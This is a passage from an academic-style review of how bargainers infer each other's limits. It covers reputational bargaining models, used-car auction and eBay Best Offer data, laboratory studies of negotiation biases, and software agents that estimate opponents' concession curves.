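The detailed models fit less well. If a union can revise its demand every day, screening predicts strikes that may be shorter than the American average of about 40 days. Models in which the firm signals by waiting predict a dispute in more than half of all negotiations, unless starting a strike carries a fixed cost. Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, point out that a union in a dispute can hold out instead of striking. Its members then keep working under the expired contract while putting pressure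 on the firm, for example by slowing down.

### Feigned stubbornness

A long refusal may not be evidence of a tight limit. In Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's 2000 model, there is a small chance that a party is stubborn and will never take less than a fixed share, which gives other parties a reason to act stubborn too. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (2021), which extends their model, describes the result as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in.

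Suppose two parties are dividing 100, each demands 60, and each thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is stubborn. Each day of delay reduces a party's eventual share by 1%. A party that gives in gets 40, so it loses 0.4 by holding out for a day. If the other side gives in, the party gains an extra 20. Waiting is therefore just worthwhile if the other side has a 2% chance of giving in each day.

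Parties that are only pretending to be stubborn therefore give in at a rate that keeps the overall chance of giving in at 2% a day, and the proportion of stubborn parties among those still refusing grows by about 2% a day. It reaches 10% after 115 days and 100% after about 230. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) describes the same rising belief that a party is stubborn and the same finite end point, and extends the model to one party in two disputes. If that party gives in on one, it reveals that it was only pretending, and both disputes end.

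After 115 days of refusal, nine in ten of the parties still refusing could accept 40 and are pretending they can't. A union or firm that took the refusals as honest would infer that the other side's limit was above 40 and conclude that there was no agreement zone. Each side expects to get only 40 on average, so delay destroys a fifth of the total.

A seller who cannot commit to its prices does not always gain by pretending that it can. KyungMin Kim studied a monopolist who may be able to commit, and found that unless the probability of this is high enough, both kinds of seller charge the competitive price immediately.

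### Who makes the offers, and what a surprise means

The main objection to these models is that small changes in the rules produce very different results. If the seller makes all the offers in quick succession, the usual Coase outcome gives the buyer almost all the gains above the lowest limit a buyer could have. If the buyer makes all the offers, it offers the seller's cost, and the seller accepts without learning anything about the buyer's limit.

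Ausubel and Deneckere found that when buyer and seller take turns making offers, buyers make only offers they know the seller will refuse, provided that responses don't depend on earlier prices. A serious offer would reveal a high limit, which the seller would exploit. With limits spread evenly from 0 to 1, this holds whenever d is above about 0.84. Counteroffers would then carry no information about the buyer's limit.

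Bayes' rule also does not specify what a seller should believe after an offer it had given zero probability. The seller may conclude that the buyer's limit is as high as possible and demand more. Buyers who fear this may keep to almost any pattern of offers the seller expects, so there are many equilibria.

One answer, proposed by Ausubel and Deneckere in 1998, is for the seller to attribute a surprising offer to a low-limit buyer, unless a high-limit buyer could do as well by making it as by playing the equilibrium. When the buyer has one of two possible limits and the two sides alternate offers, this restriction on the seller's beliefs leaves a single equilibrium outcome for almost all starting beliefs.

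Another answer is to add stubborn types, which *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022) argues gives sharp predictions even when both sides make offers. If stubborn parties are rare and their demands cover every possible share, the others agree almost at once on the split that Ariel Rubinstein derived in 1982 for bargainers with known limits, in which the more patient side gets more. *One‐sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2015) applies the approach to a case where one party's patience is hidden, which also has many equilibria without stubborn types.

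Outside options can also restore the seller's power, as Simon Board and Marek Pycia showed in 2014. Suppose the buyer can walk away at any time and get 0.1 elsewhere. The seller never charges less than the lowest limit among the remaining buyers, so the buyer with that limit gains nothing by waiting and leaves at once. The same then applies to the buyer with the next lowest limit, and so on, until nobody waits. If the item is worth between 0 and 1 to the buyer, the seller asks 0.45 and never lowers it. A refusal then means that the price is above the buyer's limit, as the naive reading assumes.

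The most recent of these answers, *More Goods Means More Commitment* (Whitmeyer, 2026), considers a seller with many goods, each worth one of two amounts to the buyer, independently of the others. If there are 100 goods, each equally likely to be worth 1 or 3, together they are worth 200 on average, with a standard deviation of only 10. A seller who makes rapid offers on each good separately earns close to 1 per good. A seller who offers all the goods together can earn close to 2 per good, provided that the number of goods grows quickly compared with the speed of offers. If offers speed up much faster than the number of goods grows, revenue falls back to 1 per good. When bundling succeeds, the seller takes nearly all the value without learning which goods the buyer values at 3.

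## Used-car auctions and eBay: estimating limits from bargaining records

The models in the previous section disagree about what a refusal means, and an outsider rarely knows which model fits a particular buyer and seller. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen 2020) avoids choosing between them. It infers buyers' and sellers' limits from records of used-car negotiations in the United States, relying mainly on an assumption that most of the models share, which is that people never accept a price worse than their limit or walk away for good from a price better than it.

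### Bargaining after a car auction

American used-car dealers buy much of their stock at wholesale auctions, which handle about 15 million cars a year. The seller, either another dealer or a large institution such as a bank or rental company, first sets a secret reserve price. An auctioneer then raises the price until one bidder is left. If the price has reached the reserve, that bidder gets the car. If not, the bidder can walk away or bargain, with the auction price as the opening offer. The auction house phones the seller, who accepts, quits or names a higher price. It then phones the buyer with any counteroffer. The calls typically come two or three hours apart.

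Larsen's records cover 264,966 attempts to sell a car at six auction houses between 2007 and 2010, half by dealers and half by institutions. They include every offer made by phone, whether or not the car sold. Among the dealers' attempts, 71% ended in a sale. Three-quarters ended with the seller's first answer, and only one buyer and seller bargained for ten rounds.

Each event in the record says something about a limit:

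| Event | What it implies |
|---|---|
| A bidder drops out at price p | The bidder's limit is p |
| The last bidder is still in at p | The bidder's limit is at least p |
| The high bidder declines to bargain | The bidder's limit is too close to p for talks to be worthwhile |
| The seller sets a secret reserve of R | The seller's limit is at most R |
| The seller accepts p | The seller's limit is at most p |
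| The seller walks away from p | The seller's limit is at least p |
| The seller makes a counteroffer | Nothing beyond what the reserve implies |

The first row holds because a bidder who leaves before the price reaches their limit may lose a car at a price they would have paid, and one who stays past their limit may overpay. Bidders therefore drop out at their limits, and the auction stops at the second-highest one.

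The reserve price is a poor guide to the seller's limit. Dealers who accepted the auction price at their first turn had set reserves averaging $7,132 but took an average of $6,003.

### From answers to distributions

Auction prices show how buyers' limits are spread. Suppose two bidders with independent limits compete for each car, and half of the auctions stop below $6,000. An auction passes $6,000 only if both limits are above it. Since that happens half the time, each bidder has a 71% chance of a limit above $6,000 (0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5). The same reasoning applies to three or more bidders, but the formula is longer.

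Sellers' limits are harder to estimate, because a seller who makes a counteroffer may have a limit above or below the auction price. Suppose that, of 100 sellers who hear an auction price of $6,000, 55 accept, 25 quit and 20 make a counteroffer. Those who accept have limits of $6,000 or less, and those who quit have limits of $6,000 or more, so the share with limits up to $6,000 is between 55% and 75%. Repeating this at every auction price gives a lower and an upper curve, and the true distribution of limits lies between them. Larsen estimates that between 56% and 80% of sellers have limits at or below a price $1,000 lower than the car's features would predict.

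Cars also differ in quality, so a seller who refuses $6,000 for a good car may be no more demanding than one who accepts $4,000 for a bad one. Larsen first removed the effect of mileage, model, age and other recorded features. Dealers could still notice things the records omit, such as a smell of smoke, which lowers both the reserve and the auction price. If the parties' limits are otherwise independent, the two prices move together only because of these unrecorded features, and their covariance equals the variance of the features' effect on price. A theorem by Ignacy Kotlarski extends this result from the variance to the whole distribution.

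### Why one seller's limit stays hidden

A seller who accepts $6,000 has a limit below that, and one who quits has a limit above it, so each response gives only one end of the range. But different sellers hear different prices. Suppose 40% of those who hear $5,000 accept it, 70% of those who hear $6,000 accept it, and all the others quit. Then 30% of sellers have limits between $5,000 and $6,000, though nobody can say which ones.

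This works only if the price a seller hears is unrelated to that seller's limit. If better cars attracted higher bids and also had sellers with higher limits, the sellers who heard $6,000 would not be comparable to those who heard $5,000.

The estimated distribution can serve as a prior for the next seller. In the example, a seller who quits at $5,000 has an even chance of a limit below $6,000 (30 in 60). This helps a buyer who deals with many such sellers, but any one of them may have a limit of $5,100 or $9,000.

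Larsen and Zhang (2021) get closer to individual sellers' values by treating the secret reserve as a choice from a menu of sale probabilities and expected revenues. A higher reserve makes a sale less likely but raises the price when there is one. Suppose a reserve of $7,000 gives a 70% chance of a sale and expected revenue of $4,340, while a reserve of $7,500 gives 65% and $4,090. The higher reserve costs the seller $250 in expected revenue and raises its chance of keeping the car by 5 percentage points. The two are equally good for a seller who values the car at $5,000 (250/0.05), so a seller who prefers the higher reserve must value it at more than that. With many closely spaced reserves, the choice identifies the seller's value. The analyst still needs thousands of other sales to estimate the menu, and has to assume that the seller knows it and chooses well.

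### How many deals the car dealers missed

To measure the losses, Larsen also had to work out which pairs traded. Under the study's assumptions, if a buyer with a given limit gets the car, so would any buyer with a higher limit at the same reserve and auction price. If 60% of such talks end in a sale, the buyers who succeeded must be the 60% with the highest limits. Larsen could therefore calculate the gains from actual bargaining without knowing what strategies the dealers followed.

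The table compares those gains with three alternatives for cars sold by dealers. The second row gives the ceiling set by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Most entries are ranges because the sellers' limits are known only to lie between two curves.

| Procedure | Chance of a deal | Average gain per negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Every agreement zone ends in a deal | 82–87% | $2,442–5,045 |
| Best procedure when limits are hidden | 70–83% | $2,397–5,029 |
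| Seller makes one final offer | 63–80% | $2,344–4,999 |
| Actual bargaining | 65% | $1,993–3,933 |

Dealers' negotiations realised 77–83% of the attainable gains, and those of large institutions realised 80–88%. About 35% of the dealers' negotiations failed, and in 49–64% of those failures a mutually acceptable deal existed. For institutions, such a deal existed in 58–69% of failures. Among all the dealers' negotiations where a deal was possible, 21–26% failed.

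Hidden limits alone explain little of the loss. The gap between the first two rows is only $9–59 per negotiation, whereas in the textbook case of evenly spread limits the best procedure loses 15.6% of the gains. Most of these sellers have limits well below the buyers', so a deal is usually possible and both sides have good reason to expect one. Larsen suggests the rest of the loss may come from the alternating calls, from an inefficient pattern of play the dealers have settled into, or from the fact that the ideal procedure would require everyone to know the distributions. The records aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

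If the seller could commit to one final offer, the two sides together would realise nearly all the attainable gains, but the buyer's average gain would fall from more than $800 to less than $650. The auction also helps by selecting the highest bidder to bargain with the seller. Larsen estimates that if sellers bargained with a random bidder instead, the two sides would lose 39–45% of the gains.

### eBay's Best Offer

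Most people who bargain on eBay do so less often than car dealers, and no auction comes first. With the Best Offer option, a seller lists an item at a price and invites offers. A buyer can pay the list price at any time or propose less, and the other side has 48 hours to accept, decline or counter. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) presents data on 88 million such listings, more than 25 million of which led to bargaining. According to the later journal version, a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, and most ended in a delayed agreement or none.

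Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets*, used 12,012 of these negotiations, covering 36 products. They left out more than half of their original data because in those negotiations a party was also negotiating with someone else, which could have changed its limit midway.

Suppose a seller lists a phone at $200. The buyer offers $140, the seller counters at $180, the buyer offers $150, and the seller declines, ending the bargaining. The seller's limit is between $150 and $180, because the seller declined $150 and offered to sell at $180. The buyer's limit is between $150 and $200, because the buyer offered $150 and never took the list price. This record fits a seller's limit of $155 and a buyer's limit of $195, in which case they missed a deal. It also fits a seller's limit of $175 and a buyer's limit of $160, in which case no deal was possible.

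Freyberger and Larsen count only the final refusal in a negotiation. If the seller declines an offer and the buyer makes another, they treat the seller as having repeated its last price. A tactical refusal can therefore distort the estimates only if it ends the talks.

These inequalities alone are consistent with an agreement zone in every failed negotiation or in none. To learn more, Freyberger and Larsen had to assume something about how opening offers relate to limits. For the most popular phone in their data, the results depend heavily on which assumption they make. People bargained over that phone 1,147 times, and 27.6% of those talks ended in a sale.

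| Added assumption | Smallest share of pairs with an agreement zone |
|---|---|
| None | 27.6% |
| At a given list price, a buyer who opens higher has a higher limit, and the pair is likelier to have a wide zone | 27.0% |
| At a given list price, a buyer who opens higher has a higher limit, and the pair's gap is at least as wide | 50.8% |
| A seller with a higher list price also has a higher limit, and so does a buyer who opens higher at a given list price | 88.9% |

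The data contradict the last assumption. Suppose one seller lists a phone at $150 and refuses $120, while another lists the same model at $200 and accepts $110. Under the assumption, the first seller's lower list price implies a lower limit than the second's, so at most $110, but the refusal means it is at least $120. Conflicts of this kind appeared for all 36 products.

Freyberger and Larsen prefer the third assumption, which they explain with two items listed at $300. If a buyer who opened at $200 reached a deal, then a pair whose buyer opened at $290 must also have had an agreement zone, even if their talks failed. For the median product, this implies that at least 37% of pairs with a zone failed to agree, and this minimum ranges from 18% to 54% across products. For the phone, at least 46% of pairs with a zone failed to agree, and at least 32% of failed talks had a zone.

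The data for every product are consistent with this assumption but don't prove it. The milder version in the second row doesn't reveal any possible deals beyond the sales that took place, so the finding that eBay users miss many deals depends on the stronger assumption. Keeping the last seller each buyer dealt with and the last buyer each seller dealt with, instead of the first, lowers the median from 37% to 31%.

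Some sellers secretly instruct eBay to accept any offer above one price and decline any below another, so their limits should lie between the two. These prices were the one independent check on the estimates of sellers' limits, because Freyberger and Larsen did not use them to make the estimates. In the 363 negotiations for the phone where sellers had set such prices, the prices were consistent with the estimated distribution, except where the estimates used the assumption that the data had already contradicted.

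### Where the assumptions may fail

Larsen assumes that each dealer's limit depends on its own customers and stock, not on what other bidders know about the car. Dealers told Larsen that they often decide what to pay before the bidding starts, sometimes with a particular customer in mind. If dealers did learn from rival bids, the price at which one dropped out would partly reflect its rivals' opinions. Larsen accepts that this probably happens to some extent, but no available method can correct for it in rising auctions.

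The assumption that nobody regrets an acceptance or an exit can fail because people also care about fairness. Backus and colleagues found that eBay users often propose the midpoint between the two latest offers, and that the other side is more likely to accept this midpoint than some offers that would leave them better off. A seller who walks away from a good price because it seems unfair will appear to have a higher limit than they really do. Language models can fail in the other direction. Bergemann and colleagues found that even leading models sometimes accept deals at a loss.

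Haggling also takes time. Backus and colleagues found that people bargain differently over cheap and expensive items, as they would if each negotiation had a fixed cost. Freyberger and Larsen include such costs in the limit. A buyer who would otherwise pay $20 but counts the trouble of bargaining as a $2 cost has a limit of $18. But if these costs vary from person to person, a buyer who hates haggling may make a higher opening offer than a more patient buyer with a higher limit, and the assumptions about opening offers can fail.

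The limits in both studies also include the outside option, so the losses are how much more a pair would have gained by trading with each other than by going elsewhere, if their prospects elsewhere stay the same.

Differences between items that the researcher cannot see are the most serious problem, because they determine which buyers' limits are paired with which sellers' limits. Suppose half of buyers have a limit of 100 and half 200, and half of sellers have a limit of 90 and half 190. If the high limits belong to phones in perfect condition and the low ones to phones with cracked screens, each buyer meets a seller with a limit 10 lower, and every pair has an agreement zone. If buyers and sellers meet at random, only three-quarters of pairs do, even though the two distributions are the same. Larsen can calculate this share from the distributions by assuming that buyers' and sellers' limits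 are independent after accounting for the car. For eBay, Freyberger and Larsen needed an assumption about the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits.

### Round numbers and messages

Matthew Backus, Thomas Blake and Steven Tadelis showed in 2019 that eBay sellers use round list prices to signal that they are willing to settle for less. Any seller can ask $200 instead of $197, so the signal is credible only if patient sellers prefer not to send it. A seller in a hurry will accept lower offers to sell sooner, but a patient seller would lose more from the lower offers than they would gain from the faster sale. The seller asking $200 may therefore have a lower limit than the one asking $197, which is another exception to the rule that higher list prices mean higher limits.

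Messages seem to help bargainers find deals. When eBay's German site began to let buyers and sellers send text during Best Offer negotiations, the chance of a sale rose. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between people who chose to write and people who did not, although messages could also raise sales by reassuring buyers about an item's condition, which would change their limits. In the American data, Freyberger and Larsen estimate that bargainers missed at least 35% of the available deals with messages and at least 39% without, but they could compare only two products and the difference was not statistically significant. They calculate a much larger effect in the laboratory experiments of Valley and colleagues, where players missed 15% of the available deals with communication and 46% without it.

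### Several issues

Backus and colleagues note that bargaining over price alone is easier to analyse than, for example, procurement contracts. A seller who refuses $150 would also refuse any lower price, so the analyst has to estimate only one number, the lowest price the seller would accept. In the pump example, the supplier might refuse a middle price with slow delivery and a long warranty. An analyst who knows that suppliers like high prices, slow delivery and short warranties can then also rule out the five deals that are no better for the supplier on any issue. Whether the supplier would accept any of the other twelve depends on how many points it gives to each term.

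Acceptances and refusals can reveal something about those points. If the supplier accepts a low price with slow delivery and a short warranty but refuses the deal above, it must value the shorter warranty more than the step from a low to a middle price. But the analyst needs both answers from the same supplier, or from suppliers with the same priorities. Phone sellers' answers can be pooled because they all prefer more money to less, whereas suppliers might refuse the same contract for different reasons. Even unlimited answers could not fix the limit in points, because doubling every score and the limit would leave every answer unchanged.

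The other steps also rely on ranking prices from low to high. An auctioneer can raise a price until one bidder remains, but a contract with a higher price and faster delivery is neither above nor below one with a lower price and slower delivery, so an analyst could not assume that whoever opens higher has a higher limit. Freyberger and Larsen also required at least 200 negotiations over each product, and few firms negotiate the same list of terms that often.

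## People estimating the other side's limit in the laboratory

Sales records show what car dealers and eBay users did, but not what they believed about each other. In a laboratory, an experimenter can give two people limits, let them bargain, and then ask each to estimate the other's limit. Richard Larrick and George Wu did this in three studies, reported in *Claiming a large slice of a small pie* (2007), and found that people consistently underestimate the width of the agreement zone.

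### Why the zone looks too small

According to Medical Xpress' *Most People Don't Bargain as Well as They Think They Do* (2007), each study had 156 to 266 business students from the University of Chicago. Some played a motorcycle manufacturer buying parts, the rest played the supplier, and they had 45 minutes to bargain over the price. In the first two studies, Larrick and Wu varied the width of the agreement zone or what each side expected the other's limit to be. In the third, they paid students for accurate estimates, so the errors are unlikely to come from lack of effort.

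In all three studies, students underestimated the width of the zone, which Larrick and Wu call the small-pie bias, and so overestimated their own share of it. On average they thought they had captured between 56% and 72%. The true average was 50%, because the two sides' shares add up to 100%. A student who captured half the zone but thought that share was 72% must have believed the zone was about 69% of its real width.

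Larrick and Wu's explanation is that bargaining exposes only some wrong guesses. Suppose the seller's limit is 100 and the buyer's is 140. Five buyers each guess the seller's limit, offer that amount, and raise the offer to 100 if the seller refuses.

| Buyer's guess and first offer | Seller's reply | Buyer's final belief about the seller's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Refuses | 100 |
| 90 | Refuses | 100 |
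| 100 | Accepts | 100 |
| 110 | Accepts | 110 |
| 120 | Accepts | 120 |
| Average: 100 | | Average: 106 |

The buyers' initial guesses of the seller's limit were right on average, but their final beliefs are too high by 6, so they think the zone is 34 wide when it is 40. Sellers refuse offers based on guesses that are too low, which leads buyers to correct them, but quickly accept offers based on guesses that are too high, so those errors remain. Sellers likewise end up with estimates of the buyer's limit that are too low.

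The size of the error depends on how widely the guesses vary and how ambitious they are. If they ran from 60 to 140 in steps of 20, the final beliefs would average 112. If they ran from 60 to 100, all five buyers would end up with the correct limit. This is one reason to open with a more aggressive offer, as Larrick and Wu recommend. They accept that an extreme offer may put the other side off, but think the benefits outweigh this risk.

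The correction works properly only if sellers never refuse an offer above their limit. If sellers with a limit of 100 turned down anything below 110, hoping for more, the five buyers would end up believing, on average, that the limit was 112, and even the greediest buyer would underestimate the agreement zone.

A buyer could avoid the bias by recognizing that a seller who accepts 120 has a limit of 120 or less. A buyer who started out thinking the limit was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 140 should now put it between 100 and 120, or 110 on average. The five buyers instead treat the acceptance as confirming their guess.

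People who make this mistake have little reason to notice it. Larrick and Wu, quoted in the Program on Negotiation's *A Worse Deal than You Think?*, point out that negotiators who always think they are getting 70% will rarely examine their skills, although long-term relationships may benefit when both sides feel they did well. The bias appeared in all three studies, but they all used students at one business school and the same parts purchase.

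### Assuming the other side wants the opposite

With several issues to settle, a negotiator also has to guess the other side's priorities. Negotiators often wrongly assume that these match their own, so that any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other.

In the pump example, the buyer gives 40 points to a low price, 40 to fast delivery and 20 to a long warranty. A buyer who made this mistake would assume that the supplier gives 40 points to a high price, 40 to slow delivery and 20 to a short warranty, when the supplier actually gives them 50, 20 and 30. The buyer would therefore think that every deal is worth 100 points to the two sides combined. Five of the 18 deals give the buyer 60 points, and the buyer would expect each of them to give the supplier 40, but they actually give the supplier between 20 and 55.

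Suppose the buyer's limit is 60 and it is truthfully told that the supplier's limit is 55. The buyer would add the two, get more than 100, and conclude that no deal was possible. It would miss the deal with a middle price, fast delivery and a short warranty. Learning the other side's limit can therefore harm a negotiator who is wrong about the other side's priorities.

*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) distinguishes two mistaken assumptions about the other side. The first is that they rank the issues as you do, which hides the chance to trade a concession on one issue for a concession on another. The second is that your interests conflict on an issue where both sides want the same thing. The two errors appeared to be unrelated. A substantial number of negotiators made the second error and settled for worse terms than both sides could have had.

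Negotiation's *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2003), a newsletter article, describes an exercise with eight issues, on two of which both sides preferred the same option. About 39% of pairs failed to choose the shared favourite on at least one of the two. Those who did choose it often thought they had beaten the other side on that issue. Like a buyer whose modest offer is quickly accepted, they could not tell from getting what they asked for that the other side wanted it too.

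In a companion chapter, Thompson and Hastie (1990) report that many negotiators became less biased in these beliefs as they talked. Negotiators' beliefs after the first five minutes predicted how well they did, but their beliefs before the start did not. People who learned about the other side's interests early also earned more than those who learned later, perhaps because they still had time to use the information. De Dreu, Koole and Steinel (2000) write in *Unfixing the Fixed Pie* that negotiators who keep the mirror-image assumption throughout are unlikely to reach agreements that serve both sides. They expected people motivated to be accurate to give up the assumption more readily.

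In these studies, the mistake is common, and five minutes can be enough to correct it. But they measure success by the quality of the deal, and the 39% figure describes pairs who left value behind on particular issues. It doesn't estimate how often the mirror-image assumption stops people from finding any deal at all, as it does for the pump buyer.

### Agreeing when there is no zone

People also make deals they should refuse. Taya Cohen, Geoffrey Leonardelli and Leigh Thompson studied this in *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* (2014) with a property sale in which the two sides' interests were incompatible and the best outcome was no deal. Teams of two or three were significantly more likely than individuals to walk away.

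Earlier, Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson (2010) reported in *The agreement bias in negotiation* that adding one teammate was enough to help negotiators avoid bad deals, and found support for two explanations. Negotiators in the role with the most information to process benefited most from a teammate, which suggests that some individuals failed to work out that the deal was bad. People negotiating alone also seemed more agreeable than teams, and agreeable behaviour was associated with a higher chance of a deal, which suggests that some wanted to be liked.

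Misunderstanding can't be the full explanation. In *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion* (2016), Tuncel and colleagues found that people chose an option that was worse for them more often when it was labeled "Agreement" instead of "Option A", and avoided a better one more often when it was labeled "Impasse" instead of "Option B". In a face-to-face negotiation, a substantial proportion accepted deals worth less than their best alternative.

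Larsen's study of car auctions and the eBay study by Freyberger and Larsen both treat a completed sale as proof that an agreement zone existed. In these experiments a sale doesn't prove that, because participants sometimes agree at a loss, as do language models. Professional car dealers probably make this mistake less often than students who have just read their instructions, but any such sales would make the estimated zones too wide.

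### When one side can see the pie

Larrick and Wu relied on what people said they believed, whereas Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, recorded every move during the talks. Each of 110 people played 120 rounds. In every round, a computer chose a sum from $1 to $6, the "pie", and showed it to only one of the two players. The pair had ten seconds to agree how much the uninformed player would get, by clicking on positions along a line. They had a deal once their positions had matched for 1.5 seconds, and otherwise both got nothing.

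The informed player's limit was the size of the pie, the most that player could hand over without losing money. The uninformed player's limit was zero. Every round therefore had an agreement zone, so whenever the players failed to agree, they missed a possible deal.

If the players are self-interested, some failures to agree are unavoidable, for a reason similar to the one behind the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. An informed player would always like to claim that the pie is smaller than it is. To keep such players honest, bargaining must fail more often when they claim a small pie than when they claim a large one. Suppose pairs split pies of up to $4 equally. A player with $4 who admits it pays $2 and keeps $2. A player with $4 who claims to have $3 pays $1.50 and keeps $2.50 if the claim succeeds. If such claims succeed only four times in five, that player keeps $2 on average and gains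 nothing by lying.

Camerer and colleagues worked out deal rates for two cases. In one, pairs always split the pie equally. In the other, they complete as many deals as they can without giving the informed player a reason to lie about the pie's size, and the uninformed player gets $2 of any pie of $4 or more.

| Pie | Deals observed | Predicted with equal splits | Predicted with as many deals as possible |
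|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 42% | 29% | 40% |
| $2 | 48% | 43% | 60% |
| $3 | 54% | 57% | 80% |
| $4 | 69% | 71% | 100% |
| $5 | 73% | 86% | 100% |
| $6 | 81% | 100% | 100% |

Deals became more common as the pie grew, as the theory requires, but even with $6 to share, about one pair in five got nothing. Overall, 61% of rounds ended in a deal, and the failures wasted about a third of the money. More than half of the deals came in the last two seconds.

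The researchers then tested whether the bargaining record could predict which pairs would fail to agree, without using the size of the pie. They chose 34 features of the record, such as the gap between the two positions and the time since either player last moved. They fitted a statistical model to seven of the eight sessions and used it to predict the outcomes in the eighth, leaving out each session in turn. From the third second on, the record predicted failure about as well as the size of the pie did, and the two together predicted it better than the pie alone.

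Pairs were less likely to reach a deal when the gap between their positions was wide, and more likely when the informed player's current offer was generous or that player kept changing their offer. Opening positions also mattered, even near the deadline. Round numbers mattered too, as pairs were more likely to fail when one player settled on half of one possible pie and the other on half of a different one.

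The opening moves did not support Larrick and Wu's advice to start high. Among pies of the same size, an uninformed player who opened $1 higher was about five percentage points less likely to get a deal, and got only about 3 cents more when there was one. At an average payoff of about $1.50 per deal, the lost deals outweighed the gain. But ten seconds leaves little time to recover from a high opening, and players who opened high may have differed in other ways.

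The predictions also apply only to settings where a deal is certain to exist. There, they pick out the talks that are likely to fail. If some pairs have no agreement zone, the same signs of a stalemate could come from two stubborn players or from two honest ones with no deal that both would accept.

This is the best replicated of the experiments here. Camerer, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Learning to Understand Bargaining Experiments*, repeated it in Taiwan with small changes, in eight sessions. The deal rate was between 62% and 66% in every version, including one with stakes five times as high and one with people who had already taken part. Deal rates again rose with the pie, and the bargaining record again predicted failures to reach a deal. Playing 120 rounds beforehand did not bring people much closer to the theory's predictions. Three of the original researchers also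 worked on the Taiwanese study, so it was not an independent test.

### What the exercises leave out

Laboratory exercises push people towards agreement. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, searched more than 175 of them and found 3,055 uses of words for agreement but only 232 of words for failure, even though they searched for more failure words. In one popular case, the parties share $18 million if they agree and lose six months and $12.5 million if they don't. A professor watching may also want a deal.

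The zones in such exercises are also unusually wide. Schweinsberg and colleagues give figures of 72–100% for common exercises, compared with about 5% for car purchases. A small misjudgement matters more when the zone is narrow. If the buyers in the earlier example had a limit of 110 instead of 140, the zone would shrink from 40 to 10, and the buyer who guessed that the seller wanted 120 would see no possible deal and leave before the seller could correct the guess. None of the five buyers lost a deal in the wider zone.

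Negotiations often fail outside the laboratory. In a survey by Schweinsberg and colleagues, people said that 29% of their most recent negotiations had ended without agreement. When asked about their latest failure, 44% said that neither side had wanted it, 39% that one side had, and 17% that both had. A party may walk away from an acceptable price to look tough to the people it will deal with next. Under Sebenius's rule, the party's limit includes that benefit, so the agreement zone is narrower than the price alone suggests. Students gain no such benefit in an exercise that ends when they hand in their forms.

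Most exercises also tell people their own limit, which they have to work out for themselves in real negotiations. In *Bargaining zone distortion in negotiations*, Schaerer, Loschelder and Swaab (2016) recruited 300 people online, asked them to imagine selling a used coffee machine, and analysed 249 responses. Some people heard a voicemail offering $80, some heard one offering $90, and some heard both. The $80 offer should not matter to someone who also has the $90 one, because their best alternative is still $90. Yet people who heard both set a lower limit for themselves, thought the next buyer would pay less, and opened with a lower price than those who heard a single offer. In a later face-to-face version, people with several alternatives also made less profitable deals.

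## Software agents that infer limits and priorities from offers

A software agent, a program that negotiates for someone, estimates the other side's limit by an explicit rule that an outsider can check, whereas Larrick and Wu's students guessed by feel. The agent's estimate of the other side's limit, priorities, deadline or strategy is called its opponent model. Agents also produce more evidence than people do because they can exchange more offers. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) note in their survey, *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, that two people may exchange only ten offers, while two agents can exchange thousands in less than a minute.

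### One offer and an assumed mark-up

The oldest and most popular way to estimate a limit is to apply Bayes' rule to the other side's offers. In an example from Zeng and Sycara's *Bayesian learning in negotiation* (1998), a buyer thinks a supplier's limit is equally likely to be $100 or $90. The buyer also believes that suppliers usually ask for 17% more than their limit, so it puts the chance of an opening ask of $117 at 30% if the limit is $100 and 5% if the limit is $90. When the supplier asks for $117, the probability that its limit is $100 rises to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.025), or 85.7%, and the buyer's average estimate rises from $95 to $98.57.

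The result depends almost entirely on the 17% mark-up. If suppliers in that trade really asked for 30% more than their limit, a supplier with a limit of $90 would open at $117, and the buyer would have grown confident of the wrong answer. Zeng and Sycara suggest that an agent could learn the right figure by dealing with the same opponent repeatedly. But they also point out that an agent can't know the other side's exact limit even after a deal, so it has nothing to check the mark-up against.

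The idea was tested on 500 simulated pairs bargaining over a price from 0 to 100. Agents that didn't learn changed their price by 1.5% at a time. Each deal's score was the product of the two sides' shares of the agreement zone, which is highest, at 0.25, when they split the zone equally.

| Who learns | Average score | Proposals exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.22 | 24 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 34 |
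| Only the buyer | 0.15 | 28 |

The score measures only how evenly the two sides split the gains. A score of 0.22 corresponds to a price about a third of the way across the agreement zone, and 0.15 to a price less than a fifth of the way across. When only the buyer learned, it gained at the supplier's expense. Zeng and Sycara drew suppliers' limits from 0 to 49 and buyers' from 50 to 100, so every pair had an agreement zone, and the simulation can't show whether learning helps an agent recognise that no deal is possible. Learning also seemed to help more when the zone was wide.

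### Fitting a concession curve

A single mark-up ignores the way that demands fall over time. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998), defined families of rules that an agent can use to produce its offers, and one of them became the standard assumption about opponents. In its simplest form, a party demands

1 − (1 − r)x^a

when a fraction x of its time has passed. Here 1 is the value of its best deal, r is its limit on the same scale, and a sets the pace. The party starts by demanding everything and reaches its limit at the deadline. If a is 1, it concedes steadily. If a is above 1, it holds out and concedes late, a style that researchers call Boulware, and if a is below 1 it concedes early.

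Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2004), in *An agenda-based framework for multi-issue negotiation*, reason that if any agreement is better than none, a party should offer its limit by its deadline. If a party stops short of its limit, the fitted limit will be too high.

If the deadline is known, two exact demands are enough to find both a and r. Suppose a party demands 0.992 when a tenth of the time has passed and 0.968 when a fifth has passed. Its total concession quadrupled from 0.008 to 0.032 while the elapsed time doubled, so a is 2. Dividing 0.008 by 0.1² gives 0.8, so r is 0.2.

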